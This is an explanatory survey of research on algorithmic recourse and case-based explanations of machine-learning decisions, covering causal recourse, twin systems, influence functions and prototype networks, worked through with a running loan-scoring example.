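In *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) base the case for recourse on the way people plan. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to get to a better job, and the job to support a family. Being refused the loan then upsets the whole plan. They cite a New Jersey study in which 42% of people with suspended driving licences reported losing their jobs, and 45% of those said they could not find another. Planning years ahead makes little sense unless people can expect to recover from such setbacks.

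Venkatasubramanian and Alfano draw on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of goods that are robust across different possible circumstances. A friend does you favours now but would also stand by you if your luck changed, so friendship is worth more than a series of favours. They argue that recourse is valuable in the same way. A person who has it can reverse the present refusal and could also reverse others that might have happened, which gives them peace of mind and a reason to trust the institutions that judge them. For readers who prefer Kant's ethics, they add that human dignity rests on the capacity to choose goals and direct one's own life. People can't use that capacity fully if they can't find out what would produce a different decision.

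If this argument is right, a flipset isn't enough, because it deals with only one refusal by one model, and the argument concerns a person's ongoing ability to put things right. The argument also doesn't show that every refusal should be reversible. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano give the example of a would-be pilot whose eyesight is too poor to fly and whose only remedy is risky surgery. They doubt that it is wise or humane to recommend the surgery, since doing so implies that anyone who declines it has only themselves to blame.

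Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also distinguish recourse from appeal, which is the remedy when a refusal was based on wrong data. The bank may not know which one an applicant needs, so they suggest that a flipset should cover both. It would tell applicants how to appeal if their file should already show the new values, and otherwise give them a deadline for making the changes.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's sharpest criticism is about who decides what people can change. Ustun and colleagues gave current debt and having a savings account as examples of things a person could change. But an American with a large student loan at a high interest rate may never be able to pay it down, and can rarely discharge it through bankruptcy. An undocumented immigrant may not be able to open a savings account. A person may also be able to study for a degree or work overtime to pay off debts, but not both.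 Some people can't act alone, such as a hospital patient on morphine whose family has to deal with the insurer. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano want panels of experts and affected people to decide which actions count, because software developers have no special knowledge of these people's lives.

### Between a feature and a life

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) identifies four assumptions in advice about features. The first is that a change in a feature clearly corresponds to an action a person can take. An applicant told to increase their income might change jobs, ask for a raise or work longer hours. Suppose the lender considers both income and length of employment. An applicant who moves to a better-paid job starts again at zero on length of employment and may be refused again. An applicant who waits for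 a raise improves on both features and may need a smaller increase than the explanation stated.

The second assumption is that the spread of values in the training data can show which changes are comparable. Under the distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend, that spread determines whether the explanation names the loan applicant's income or debt, but it does not reflect how much money, time or effort either change would take.

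The third assumption is that a loan can be considered apart from the rest of life. Advice to stay in the same job is poor for someone who needs the health insurance another job offers. A higher income brings many benefits besides a loan, so an applicant may reasonably prefer to raise their income even if another change would make it easier to get the loan.

Fourth, advice tends to treat the model as stable, monotonic and limited to yes or no. A model is monotonic in a feature if moving that feature in the recommended direction never hurts the applicant. The loan rule has this property for both income and debt. A more complex model might rate people with two to four years in their job above those with five, so an applicant who waited too long would lose the benefit. Lenders also set interest rates as well as approving or refusing loans. A flipset for a high-interest loan may not help a borrower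 who wants only a low-interest one, and who may not realise that a different flipset exists for it.

A bank could improve its advice by learning more about its applicants, including their health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox, because the bank would have to intrude on applicants' privacy to respect their choices. Showing many alternatives lets applicants choose for themselves, but could allow outsiders to reconstruct the model. The bank also has considerable power over which changes to mention, and could steer applicants toward the interest rate that earns it the most money. Even a well-meant explanation that picks the easiest change may hide that a decision depended largely on race, leaving the applicant to believe they controlled the outcome. Barocas and colleagues suggest requiring lenders to disclose how they generate explanations, and consider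 a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like the duty a lawyer owes a client.

### Counting the effects of an action

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, address the problem that changing one feature can change others. They represent the world as a structural causal model, a set of equations that state how each variable depends on its causes and on hidden influences. An action is an intervention that replaces the equation for one variable with a chosen value and leaves the other equations in place. They look for the intervention that takes the least effort and results in features that get the desired decision. Only the person's own actions count as effort, not the further changes those actions cause.

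Suppose each extra £1,000 of income lowers the applicant's debt by £200, perhaps because they use part of any raise to pay it off. The equation for debt is

D = U − 0.2I,

where U stands for everything else that affects this person's debt. The calculation has three steps:

1. Work out the hidden part from the present facts. Since 5 = U − 0.2 × 30, U is 11.
2. Apply the action by setting income to 30 + r, where r is the rise.
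3. Predict what follows. Debt becomes 11 − 0.2 × (30 + r) = 5 − 0.2r, and the score becomes 2(30 + r) − 3(5 − 0.2r) = 45 + 2.6r.

The score reaches 60 when r is 15 ÷ 2.6, or about 5.77. An income of about £35,770 is therefore enough, because the debt falls to about £3,850 without a separate decision to reduce it. The counterfactual that held debt constant specified a rise of £7,500. It was true of the decision rule, but as advice it overstates the rise this applicant needs by about £1,730.

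Karimi and colleagues prove that turning a counterfactual directly into an action guarantees success only if the features it changes have no effects on other features. They also prove that, if the causal model is correct, the intervention requiring the least effort never requires more effort than a feasible action taken from a counterfactual, because the search for interventions includes that action.

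The causal approach also allows for features that people can change only indirectly. A person can't set their credit score, but it may rise when their salary or savings do. An action can also add to a feature's usual value. Someone who borrows from relatives to increase their savings will probably go on saving part of their salary, so Karimi and colleagues keep the equation for savings and add the borrowed sum to its result.

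They tested the method on German credit data. For one 32-year-old man, a standard search recommended waiting six years before applying for the same loan. The causal search recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which also shortened the predicted repayment period from 24 months to 22. By their measure, the causal recommendation required 42% less effort. Across 50 refused people, actions from standard methods required on average 39% more effort than the causal ones when the classifier was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree.

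The researchers calculated these savings from a causal model that they fitted to the data with linear regression, and nobody carried out the recommended actions. The experiment shows how much advice can improve if the model's equations are right, but it doesn't test whether they are.

### When the causal model is unknown or wrong

Under the loan rule, the bank's advice depends on those equations. If the bank believes that extra income reduces debt, it tells the applicant to earn £5,770 more. The table shows the score the applicant would get after doing so in each of four possible financial situations.

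| Effect of each extra £1,000 of income on debt | Rise in income needed (£ thousands) | Score after a rise of 5.77 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by £200 | 5.77 | 60 |
| No change | 7.5 | 56.5 |
| Rises by £200 | 10.71 | 53.1 |
| Rises by £700 | No rise is enough | 44.4 |

In the last row, the extra debt takes away more points than the income adds, so the advice leaves the applicant slightly worse off. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a loan depends on the gap between income and spending. If spending rises at least as fast as income, no increase in income will help.

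Better data can correct some of these mistakes, but Plečko and colleagues describe one that no ordinary study could detect. Suppose applicants need a score of at least 1, and a training course affects it. Without the course, each person's score equals a hidden influence U, which varies symmetrically around zero. In one causal model, the course adds 1, giving 1 + U. In the other, it also reverses the sign of U, giving 1 − U.

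Someone who has a score of 0.5 without the course would rise to 1.5 and pass under the first model, but stay at 0.5 and fail under the second. Because U is as likely to be 0.5 as −0.5, people who take the course have the same spread of scores in both models. A randomised trial could not distinguish the models, because it compares groups of people and each person either takes the course or does not. So even if the bank knows its own decision rule perfectly, it may not know whether the advice would work for this individual.

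An earlier paper, *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020), relied on less causal knowledge. According to Plečko and colleagues, it required data and a diagram of what causes what, but not the full equations. Users could either assume that hidden influences simply add to each variable or accept recommendations that were less specific to the person.

Plečko and colleagues object to a further assumption in this work, that a person's hidden circumstances stay the same until they try again. Their example is a student who skipped the teaching assistants' office hours and failed an exam with a score of 0, when the pass mark was 1. Attending would add 1 point, enough to pass on the second attempt if nothing else changed. But the score also depends on ability, which stays the same, and on stress and sleep, which will be different on the day. With the example's numbers, somebody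 who knows only the first result should give the student a one-in-two chance of passing.

They therefore search for the least demanding action whose probability of success is high enough. Estimating that probability from ordinary records requires what they call post-recourse stability. Roughly, circumstances that the action doesn't affect must stay the same, and those that vary must follow the same pattern as before. The estimate also requires an assumption about how closely a person's results before and after the action are related.

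With records of the same people before and after they act, researchers can test that assumption. They can also estimate the effects when stability fails, although the theoretical guarantee for that case covers only linear relationships. Barocas and colleagues had called for similar records for a more practical reason, so that lenders could tell new applicants which changes had led to approval for earlier applicants in similar circumstances. But such records cover only people who managed to act, so a lender would still need to consider whether a new applicant could do the same.

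### Fitting the advice to the person

The loan applicant may be unable to raise their income because they care for a parent, while another with identical figures could easily work more hours. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, propose asking people what they can change before generating any advice. Applicants would first mark the features they can't change, and the search would keep those fixed. They could also rank or score the others by difficulty, and the search would penalize changes to the harder ones more heavily.

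Budde and colleagues tested the effect on simulated loan applications based on the German credit data. Each simulated applicant could change a random selection of four features: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. The researchers compared an exact search, which used the true causal equations, with a neural network trained to produce recommendations much faster. They counted a recommendation as plausible if the resulting profile was at least as likely in the data as the applicant's original one. The exact search had to meet this condition, while training only encouraged the network to meet it.

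| Features each person could change | Exact search: action succeeds | Neural network: action succeeds | Neural network: result is plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

A system that assumed everyone could change all four features would look far more helpful than it was. With two changeable features, the exact search found an acceptable action for only about half of people. The network still reported success for nearly everyone, but more than half of its recommendations led to unusual profiles that might be hard to attain. The plausibility requirement explains part of the drop in the exact search's success rate, but the rate also fell without that requirement.

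When people ranked all four features but ruled none out, the exact search succeeded as often as before. The share of people whose advice included their hardest feature fell from 61% to between 39% and 49%, depending on how the researchers converted ranks into numerical scores. Many people would still be told to change the feature they found hardest to change, and that advice would be useless to anyone who had ranked it last because they could not change it at all.

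Budde and colleagues also used the simulation to look for unfairness that standard audits would miss. They assigned race at random, so it had no connection with income, savings or the decision. Each applicant could change two features. For white applicants, these were much more likely to be income and savings, and for non-white applicants, the size and length of the loan. This alone produced differences in how much effort recourse took and how plausible it was, and non-white women fared worst. Because the researchers invented these limits, the result shows that such a disparity could arise and stay hidden, but not that it exists among real borrowers.

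Asking applicants about their circumstances takes time and may intrude on their privacy. *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (Galwaduge and Samarabandu, 2026) covers a related case in which a lender starts with only part of an applicant's information. The method selects the further facts that would add most to the explanation relative to the burden of obtaining them. On seven datasets, it needed substantially fewer features than existing methods and predicted about as accurately.

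Better questions can stop a bank from giving advice that an applicant can't follow, but some applicants may still have no workable option. For them, Budde and colleagues suggest that governments or other third parties could share the burden of change.

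## The case for explaining by similar cases

Good advice on recourse depends on knowing what a person can change and what each change would lead to. Explaining a decision by a similar case doesn't require this knowledge. A bank, for example, can find a similar earlier applicant in its records, and the refused applicant can compare that case with their own.

Advocates of case-based explanation argue that people already explain things this way. Chen, Li and colleagues point out in *This Looks Like That* (2018) that radiologists compare a suspected tumour on an X-ray with images of typical tumours. Poché and colleagues give the example of players who approach a new video game with skills from games they already know.

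Similar cases can also explain decisions about inputs that have no named features. A loan file has named columns, so a bank can tell an applicant that a higher income would have helped. A photograph consists of thousands of pixels, and nobody would learn much from hearing that pixel 4,012 should have been darker. But anyone can compare two photographs without being told which features to look at.

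Finally, a case taken from the records describes a real person, so its details are always possible. The counterfactual search on law students sometimes returned grades and race codes that no student could have. But because the person is real, showing their case may breach their privacy.

### From case-based reasoning to twin systems

Case-based reasoning is an AI technique that solves a new problem by adapting the solution of a similar, earlier one. A system for valuing houses, for instance, retrieves similar houses that have sold, reuses their prices, revises the estimate to allow for an extra bedroom, and retains the result for later valuations. The retrieved houses explain the estimate because the system derived it from their prices.

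Neural networks offered accurate predictions but no such explanation. *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) dates the first attempts to combine neural networks with case-based reasoning to 1989, and the first systems that used cases to explain a network's predictions to 1999. That year, a South Korean group used a network to make predictions and retrieved similar cases to explain them. Their similarity measure gave more weight to features that changed the network's output most when set to zero. Caruana and colleagues, in Los Angeles, explained a network's predictions of death from pneumonia by finding earlier patients who had produced similar activations. In the mid-2000s, an Irish group varied a case slightly, recorded how the network's answers changed, and fitted a simple local model to decide which features should count when searching for similar cases.

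Keane and Kenny call such a pair a twin system. The network and the retrieval system run side by side on the same data, and only the network makes predictions. They checked 1,102 search results and found 21 distinct twin systems. Fewer than five of the papers they examined had adequately tested whether the cases helped people understand the model.

We learn more about a model from a case if the model used that case to make its decision. A second bank might have no formula and simply give each applicant the decision that the most similar earlier applicant received. Both banks could tell our applicant that they had refused somebody with an income of 31 and a debt of 6, but only the second bank used that record to reach its decision. The first bank's loan rule would have refused the applicant even if the bank had no earlier records.

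### Retrieving cases beside the model

The simplest way to find similar cases is to compare recorded values, such as income and debt. This search would find the same applicants even if the bank decided loans by tossing a coin, so it reveals nothing about how the model works.

A search can instead compare activations, as Caruana and colleagues did with the last layer before the output. Two patients with identical values there would get identical predictions, however different their symptoms. A neighbour chosen this way therefore shows that the network represents the two inputs similarly at that layer. But the search may also count activations that hardly affect the output.

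Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, compare contributions instead. In a model that adds up weighted features, a feature's contribution is its value times its weight. The applicant's income contributes 2 × 30 = 60 to the score, and the debt contributes −3 × 5 = −15. The search has three steps:

1. Calculate the contributions for every case in the training data.
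2. Calculate them for the new case.
3. Retrieve the training cases whose contributions are closest to those of the new case.

The table applies this to six earlier applicants. Each distance is the sum of the absolute differences from the present applicant.

| Income | Debt | Score | Decision | Distance by recorded values | Distance by contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 6 | 44 | Refused | 2 | 5 |
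| 30 | 9 | 33 | Refused | 4 | 12 |
| 35 | 5 | 55 | Refused | 5 | 10 |
| 36 | 3 | 63 | Approved | 8 | 18 |
| 40 | 5 | 65 | Approved | 10 | 20 |
| 41 | 6 | 64 | Approved | 12 | 25 |

The person with an income of 30 and a debt of 9 is closer to the applicant in recorded values than the person with 35 and 5. Comparing contributions reverses the order, because the rule weights a pound of debt more heavily than a pound of income. Two people's scores also can't differ by more than the total difference in their contributions, a guarantee that recorded values don't provide. The applicant is 15 points short, so the rule must also refuse anyone whose contributions differ from the applicant's by less than 15 in total.

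In a neural network, a feature's effect can vary from one input to another, so its contribution can't be calculated by multiplying its value by a single weight. Kenny and Keane estimate these contributions with feature attribution methods such as DeepLIFT, which work backwards from the output through the layers. For images, they estimate the contributions of values in a late layer, since single pixels mean little.

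They tested the method by measuring how often the retrieved cases had the label that the network predicted for the new case. Across seven datasets, agreement averaged 91.1% for a search on unweighted features and 99.0% for the best contribution method. On data from the board game Connect-4, it rose from 81.2% to 100%. For image networks, agreement averaged 84.9% for a search on activations and 99.6% for a search on contributions.

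The test was generous. Kenny and Keane removed training cases that the network itself had misclassified, although they report that leaving them in barely changed the ranking of the methods. Also, when a network chooses among several classes, the method calculates contributions to the class the network has already predicted, so the search starts with information about the answer it has to match.

Even perfect agreement would only show that the twin reproduces the network's decision rule on the test data. Similarly, the bank's two programs approve the same people but calculate the score by different steps. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) treats high agreement as evidence that the twin has captured the network's decision-making process, which is more than the test can show. The 2019 paper made a weaker claim, describing twin systems as closer to justification,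 which gives evidence for an answer, than to transparency, which shows how the system reached it.

One of Kenny and Keane's examples is a handwritten 6 that the network classified as a 0. The search returned three training images labelled 0 that look very much like a 6. A developer might suspect that these images caused the mistake, but similarity alone can't confirm it.

### Estimating which cases shaped the model

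To check that suspicion, the developer could delete the odd zeros, retrain the network and see whether it still misreads the 6. Repeating this for each training image would take far too long, but influence functions estimate the result without retraining. According to Poché and colleagues, influence functions come from statistics in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang popularised them in machine learning in 2017.

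Suppose a lender predicts the loss on any defaulted loan as the average of five past losses, which were 2, 4, 4, 4 and 16 (in thousands of pounds). The prediction is 6. Without the loss of 16, it would be 14 ÷ 4 = 3.5. An influence function estimates this change from the existing model. Here it takes the difference between the loss of 16 and the prediction, 16 − 6 = 10, and divides it by the number of examples, 5. This gives an estimated drop of about 2, from 6 to 4. The true drop is 2.5, but with thousands of examples the error would be tiny.

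For a model with many parameters, the estimate is

change in error on the new case ≈ (1/n) g(new)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(old)

Here n is the number of training examples, and "old" is the example to remove. Each g is a gradient, which lists how much the error on one case changes when each parameter changes slightly. H describes how the average training error curves around the current parameters, and so how strongly the data constrain them. If the result is large and positive, removing the old example would increase the model's error on the new case.

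Influence is also a kind of counterfactual, but it changes the training data rather than the input. It concerns how the model got its parameters and doesn't show how the model uses them to assess an applicant.

### Testing the measures against each other

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, applied three tests to 14 ways of choosing cases, using image, text and tabular data. In the first test, they ranked the training examples by relevance to a new input, once with a trained model and once with random parameters. If the two rankings match, the choice of case doesn't depend on what the model learned. The second test checked whether the top-ranked example had the class the model predicted for the new input, since an explanation like "this is a cat because that dog looks similar" makes no sense. The third used classes made up of smaller groups,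 such as animals divided into cats and frogs, and checked whether the top-ranked example for a cat was also a cat.

| How the method chooses a case | Depends on the trained model | Same class | Same smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between recorded values | No | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| Distance between last-layer activations | Yes | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Influence function | Yes | 37.2% | 30.9% |
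| Influence function, adjusted for size | Yes | 77.9% | 65.9% |
| Angle between gradients | Yes | 99.6% | 75.3% |

Comparing the activations of all layers together failed the first test, because on some datasets the trained and random models produced similar rankings.

Influence functions did badly on the other two because a few training examples had extremely large gradients. These examples ranked highest for many inputs, whatever their class. Hanawa and colleagues recommend comparing only the angle between gradients, which removes the effect of their size.

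However, the measure's near-perfect score is partly a result of how it is calculated. They show that for a simple linear classifier, the measure multiplies the similarity of the inputs by the similarity of the model's errors on them. Two examples with the same label can never have errors that point in opposite directions, so the measure favours examples from the same class.

The class tests also measure whether an explanation looks sensible, which is different from whether the model relied on the case. If a mislabelled dog photograph caused the network to mistake dogs for cats, a developer would want to see it, but a method that found it might fail a class test. Only the first test concerns faithfulness to the model, and it is a minimum requirement, because a method can depend on the trained model and still pick cases that had little to do with the decision.

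### Checking influence by removing data

An influence estimate is a prediction about retraining, so researchers can check it by retraining the model. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found fairly accurate estimates for small, shallow networks but frequent errors for deep ones such as ResNet-50, a standard image network. On ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs, the estimates were highly imprecise. The network's depth and width, the training settings and the choice of test image affected their accuracy.

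One problem is that the formula assumes training has found the single best set of parameters, at the bottom of a bowl-shaped error surface. Deep networks have far more irregular surfaces, and developers usually stop training before the error reaches a minimum. Another problem is that a slight change to an image can alter the influence of training examples on it. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) shows this mathematically, and also shows that for a simple network the sensitivity grows with the number of input values.

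Defenders of influence functions have questioned the tests. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, considered the cause of the failures still unclear and re-examined the earlier experiments and the procedures for validating the estimates. Poché and colleagues report another reply, from Bae and colleagues, who argue that retraining from scratch is the wrong comparison for influence functions in deep networks. In their view, the functions estimate roughly how the current model would change if it had to forget one example while keeping its other predictions close to what they were.

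This reply may justify the method mathematically, but a developer who asks whether deleting the odd zeros would fix the network still needs to know how it would behave if retrained without them.

Retraining is also an awkward standard. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that the measured effect of removing one example depends heavily on chance, because two training runs on identical data produce different models. Removing examples one at a time can also miss their combined effect. Suppose a hundred web pages repeat the same fact. A model trained without one of them would still learn the fact from the other ninety-nine, so each page appears to have almost no influence, even if the model would not know the fact with all hundred removed.

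Both problems matter for language models, whose training data contain a lot of repetition. Researchers use influence methods to trace a model's output to the training documents that influenced it. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) stresses that the aim is to find documents that caused an output, even if they don't share its wording. An ordinary text search could find a document that merely contains the same phrase.

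A proper check takes a lot of computation even for a small model. *LoRIF* (2026) trained GPT2-small 2,550 times to measure the effects of removing just 50 training examples, one at a time. It used 50 random starting points, and from each it trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one example. Models with the same starting point also went through the data in the same order, so that random differences would not hide the effect of the missing example.

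Other tests measure the effect of groups of training examples. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes a common one, which retrains models on random subsets of the data and checks whether the influence scores predict the models' outputs. The paper also builds artificial training sets to vary repetition, the number of facts or the amount of distracting text while keeping everything else fixed. The bidirectional-gradient paper uses a test that takes less computation to check how the selected documents affect the likelihood of the output, and validates this test by retraining without those documents.

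According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), several recent studies found that influence scores correspond only weakly to what happens when researchers remove or reweight examples in a language model's training data. The paper also tests rewriting the responses in influential examples, and compares this with deleting those examples or giving them more weight. *Concept Influence* (2026) extends the analysis from single outputs to any behaviour that researchers can express as a suitable mathematical function of the model's parameters. A list of influential documents is a good place to start looking for the source of a behaviour, but confirming the source requires changing the data and training the model again.

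### Models that decide by comparison

Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by making the comparison part of the model. Their network, ProtoPNet, identifies bird species by comparing parts of a photograph with prototypes. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives the example of a bird identified as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and wing bars look like those of typical clay-coloured sparrows.

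The network classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. Its first layers turn the photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 patches and describe each patch by a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version.
2. It measures the distance between each patch and each prototype, which is a list of the same length. There are ten prototypes for each of 200 species.
3. It converts each distance into a similarity score and keeps the highest score for each prototype.
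4. For each species, it multiplies the scores by learned weights and adds them up. The species with the highest total wins.

The similarity score is log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where d is the distance and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A squared distance of 1 gives a score of about 0.7, and a squared distance of 0.01 gives about 4.6. In a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.499 against a woodpecker head prototype and the wing scored 4.392 against a wing prototype. Each weight starts training at 1, and with those weights the two scores would add 10.891 to the woodpecker's total.

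During training, the network learns to place patches near prototypes of the right species and away from those of other species. Chen and colleagues then replace each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so they can show a piece of a real photograph for every prototype.

Adding prototypes to six standard image networks changed their accuracy by between −3.5 and +2.9 percentage points. Combining several prototype networks raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to that of the best models of the time.

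Chen and colleagues emphasise that the network uses these explanations to classify the bird. This is a much stronger reason to consider them faithful than there is for a twin system's explanations. The similarity scores and weights are part of the network's internal state, and anyone can add them up to get the species totals. However, the first layers, which decide what counts as similar, are an ordinary neural network and just as hard to understand as any other.

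Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* whether the image parts a network scores as similar also look similar to people. They took photographs in which the network had matched a bird's head to a head prototype and added noise too faint for people to see. The network still classified the species correctly, but it now matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach. Across 200 photographs, they could move at least one of the five best matches to an arbitrary place in 99.5% of cases for one network and 93% for another.

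Somebody has to design this noise, so it might never occur in practice. Hoffmann and colleagues' other experiment is more worrying because it needs no attacker. They compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves marks that people barely notice. Such differences in compression could easily arise when photographs come from different sources. The networks learned to use the marks. Their accuracy was 80–82% on test photographs with the same pattern of compression, but fell to 45–50% on the uncompressed originals.

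The explanations did not reveal this. They showed part of a compressed photograph beside a similar-looking part of a training photograph, and the match seemed reasonable. When Hoffmann and colleagues fed in the uncompressed version, which looks almost the same to a person, the similarity score dropped sharply. The network had compared those two patches, so the explanation was faithful to that step of its processing, but a person looking at it would still have drawn the wrong conclusion about what the network had learned.

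Changes to training partly fix these problems. Training one network on deliberately disturbed images cut the noise attack's success rate from 99.5% to 34%, but also lowered the network's accuracy from 75.8% to 56.3%. Randomly compressing training photographs of all species worked better against the JPEG problem. It restored accuracy on the originals to between 76% and 78% and made the similarity scores steadier, but didn't fully solve the problem. Hoffmann and colleagues don't reject prototype networks, but they urge particular care in fields such as medical imaging, where people are much worse at noticing an odd match than they are with birds.

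### Which shared features mattered

The compressed photographs are an extreme example of a general difficulty. Two similar cases share many features, and showing them together doesn't reveal which of those features the model relied on. Poché and colleagues describe two objects that are both red and round. A person may assume that the colour made them similar when the model relied on the shape.

The same thing happens with the loan. The applicant has an income of 30 and a debt of 5, and learns that the bank also refused someone with an income of 31 and a debt of 6. Both refusals fit a rule that refuses everyone with an income below 35, a rule that refuses everyone with a debt above 4, and the bank's actual rule. The nearest unlike neighbour, who got the loan with an income of 36 and a debt of 3, doesn't help to distinguish the rules, because all three would approve that person.

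The more features two cases share, the harder it is to tell which ones affected the decision. If a refused applicant is shown another refused applicant from the same town and trade, they may suspect that one of these facts counted against them. Choosing the similar case by comparing how much each feature contributed to the score is less arbitrary, because the search gives little weight to facts that hardly affect the score. But the applicant can't tell which facts those were unless the bank also shows the contributions.

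*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) tests which visual properties a prototype network relies on when it matches image patches. The method changes one property of an image at a time, such as its hue or shape, and measures how much the similarity score changes. If changing the hue lowers the score sharply and changing the shape barely affects it, the network matched the patches mainly by colour. The case alone could not show this, so the method in effect adds a counterfactual about the similarity score. It can only test properties that someone thought to change, so it could easily miss an unexpected one such as JPEG compression.

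### Building counterfactuals from real cases

Comparing two cases shows the effect of a feature more clearly when the cases differ in little else. This is why Keane and Smyth call a nearest unlike neighbour a "good" counterfactual only if it differs from the new case in at most two features. Their example is an app that estimates whether someone has drunk too much to drive. A man who weighs 80 kg has had six units of alcohol in an hour on an empty stomach, and is over the limit. Seeing a man with the same details who took an hour and a half to drink them, and was under the limit, helps him much more than seeing a woman who drank 6.5 units in three hours on a full stomach.

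Good counterfactuals of this kind are rare. Keane and Smyth compared pairs of cases with opposite outcomes in 20 widely used datasets. In nearly all of the datasets, fewer than 1% of the pairs differed in only one or two features. In a set of German credit records with 20 features, almost every pair differed in more than four. Exact matching makes good counterfactuals look rarer, since it treats incomes of £30,000 and £30,001 as different, but allowing a small tolerance did not change the results much.

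They therefore use the few good pairs as patterns for building new counterfactuals. Suppose the bank wants to change only one of the applicant's two features. Its records contain a suitable pair, the refused applicant with an income of 31 and a debt of 6 and an approved one with 41 and 6. The method then works as follows:

1. Find the pair whose refused member is most similar to the applicant.
2. Keep the applicant's own value for the feature on which the pair agrees, here a debt of 5.
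3. Take the approved member's value for the feature on which they differ, here an income of 41.
4. Run the model on the result. The score is 82 − 15 = 67, so this is a valid counterfactual.
5. If the model had still refused, or to look for a smaller change, try the incomes of other approved applicants, starting with the most similar one. An income of 36 scores only 57, but an income of 40 scores 65 and is closer to the applicant's present income than 41.

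This method can't find the smaller rise to 37.5, because no approved applicant in the records has that income. But it only suggests incomes that real applicants have had.

In five datasets, on average only 11% of cases had a good counterfactual among the real records, even with some tolerance in matching. Copying values from a similar pair raised this to just over 40%, and trying further neighbours raised it to nearly 94%. The new counterfactuals were also slightly closer to the original case than the real ones, when the closer result was used whenever both steps succeeded.

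However, the method loses part of the appeal of using real cases, because it takes every value from a real person but may combine them in a way that matches no one. For example, if it took the length of employment from one file and kept the age from another, it could describe a 20-year-old who has been in the same job for fifteen years.

Keane and colleagues describe a related method for data recorded over time, such as the electrical signal of a heartbeat. It starts from a real signal with the opposite classification and finds the stretch that most influences the network's classification. It then uses that stretch to alter the original signal, leaving the rest unchanged. Unlike Keane and Smyth's method, this one usually uses information from inside the network to choose which part to change.

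Cases can also show which changes would not have been enough. The bank could tell the applicant, "Even if your income had been £35,000, we would have refused you." Researchers call this a semi-factual explanation. The applicant in the records with an income of 35 and a debt of 5 is an example. The most useful example lies as far as possible from the new case without crossing the decision boundary. Keane and colleagues suggest that such explanations could prevent wasted effort, as when a farmer learns that doubling the fertiliser would not increase the yield.

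They also describe a method that alters an image to produce an "even if" image, which is no longer a real case. The method finds features that would be unusual in the opposite class, replaces them one by one with values more typical of that class, and stops just before the classification changes.

An "even if" case works especially well together with an unlike neighbour. The bank refused someone with an income of 35 and a debt of 5 and approved someone with an income of 40 and the same debt. These two cases rule out both mistaken rules above, since one would have approved the person earning 35 and the other would have refused the person earning 40. The applicant can also see that, with a debt of 5, the decision changes at an income somewhere between £35,000 and £40,000.

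The loan rule's decision changes only once in that range. A more complicated model might approve an income of 36, refuse 37 and approve 38, and the same two cases would not show this.

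## The case for looking inside the model

The applicant can learn a good deal about a refusal from a counterfactual or a similar case without learning how the model produced it. Researchers who study models' internals argue that no amount of evidence about a model's behaviour can replace knowledge of how it works inside, and that people sometimes need that knowledge.

### One decision rule, two programs

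Two models can apply the same decision rule but compute it differently, like the two programs that calculate the loan score by different steps. Every counterfactual true of one is also true of the other, so someone who knew them all still couldn't tell which steps a model uses.

Programs that make the same decision for every applicant can differ in much more than their arithmetic. One bank runs a formula program, which calculates 2I − 3D from an applicant's income I and debt D, and approves if the result is at least 60. Another bank runs a two-case program, which contains no weights and no threshold. It stores an approved applicant with income 47 and debt 7, and a refused one with income 43 and debt 13. It gives each new applicant the decision of the closer stored case, and approves if both are equally close.

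The two-case program measures closeness by squared straight-line distance. For the applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 5, the distances are:

- to the approved case, (30 − 47)² + (5 − 7)² = 289 + 4 = 293
- to the refused case, (30 − 43)² + (5 − 13)² = 169 + 64 = 233

The refused case is closer, so the program refuses the applicant, just as the formula program does. To see that the programs agree about everyone else, subtract the distance to the approved case from the distance to the refused one:

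(I − 43)² + (D − 13)² − (I − 47)² − (D − 7)² = 4(2I − 3D − 60)

The squared terms cancel, and what remains is zero or more exactly when 2I − 3D is at least 60. Both programs therefore have the same decision boundary, the straight line halfway between the two stored cases.

| Income | Debt | Score in the formula program | Distance to approved case | Distance to refused case | Decision of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
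| 30 | 5 | 45 | 293 | 233 | Refused |
| 35 | 5 | 55 | 148 | 128 | Refused |
| 37.5 | 5 | 60 | 94.25 | 94.25 | Approved |
| 30 | 0 | 60 | 338 | 338 | Approved |
| 36 | 3 | 63 | 137 | 149 | Approved |

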